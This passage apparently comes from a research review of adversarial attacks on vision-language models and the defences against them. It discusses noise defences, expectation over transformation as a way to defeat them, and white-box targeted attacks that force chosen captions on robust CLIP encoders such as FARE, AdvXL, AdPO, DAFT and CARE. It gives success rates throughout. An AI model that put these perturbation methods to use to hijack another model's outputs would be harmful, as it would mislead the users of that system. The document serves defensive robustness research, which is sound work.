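They tested noise only against untargeted attacks. It might work even better against an attack that aims for an exact sentence, because changing one word is enough to make that attack fail. If each of nine target words survived the noise 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sentence would survive only 63% of the time.

An attacker who expects noise can prepare for it. Instead of making the target caption likely for one image, the attacker minimises

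the average of loss(x + δ + η) over many random draws of the noise η

This method, called expectation over transformation, looks for a perturbation that works under most draws of the noise, for example by giving each target word a large enough lead over the alternatives that noise rarely reverses it. Malik and colleagues used an untargeted version that averaged over several noisy copies, and noise still helped the defense considerably.

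They nevertheless say that the defence does not protect against an attacker with full knowledge who adapts to it. They give no success rates for such an attacker and don't explain exactly how this case differs from the one they tested. Their caution makes sense, because noise leaves the encoder as fragile as it was and only makes the attacker's gradient less reliable. An attacker can estimate the gradient better with more noise draws and more iterations, and one who could predict the exact noise would include it in the calculation. The operator can't keep adding noise in response, because too much also worsens the captions of clean images.

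The robust encoders don't depend on secrecy. The targeted attacks on FARE and the AdvXL encoders used the defended model's own weights and gradients. Malik and colleagues also attacked their most robust model with two methods from outside the APGD family, including Carlini and Wagner's, and its scores stayed about the same. The encoders are therefore less likely to resist only one particular attack, although a method designed specifically against them could still do better.

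### Fine-tuning methods since FARE

Researchers have continued to improve the less compute-intensive approach of fine-tuning CLIP. AdPO trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs on clean images and reject those caused by attacks. Malik and colleagues found that AdPO beat FARE on clean and attacked images but was about as weak as FARE against the ensemble attack.

DAFT, from *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), raised the average caption CIDEr score under attack at 8/255 by 8.0 points over TeCoA and by 1.8 over FARE. Malik and colleagues found a much larger gap of 28.6 points between AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE, although the two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable. DAFT's gains are in caption quality and don't show how often an attacker could still force a chosen sentence.

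*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces another robust encoder, CARE, and reports how quickly FARE's accuracy falls when attacks exceed its training budget. FARE trained at 2/255 was 70.6% accurate on clean images, 44.6% at 2/255 and 18.6% at 4/255. In the targeted test on LLaVA, attacks at 4/255 had produced the target caption only 2.0% of the time against an encoder trained the same way. Attacks can therefore make an encoder misread most images while rarely producing the exact caption the attacker wants.
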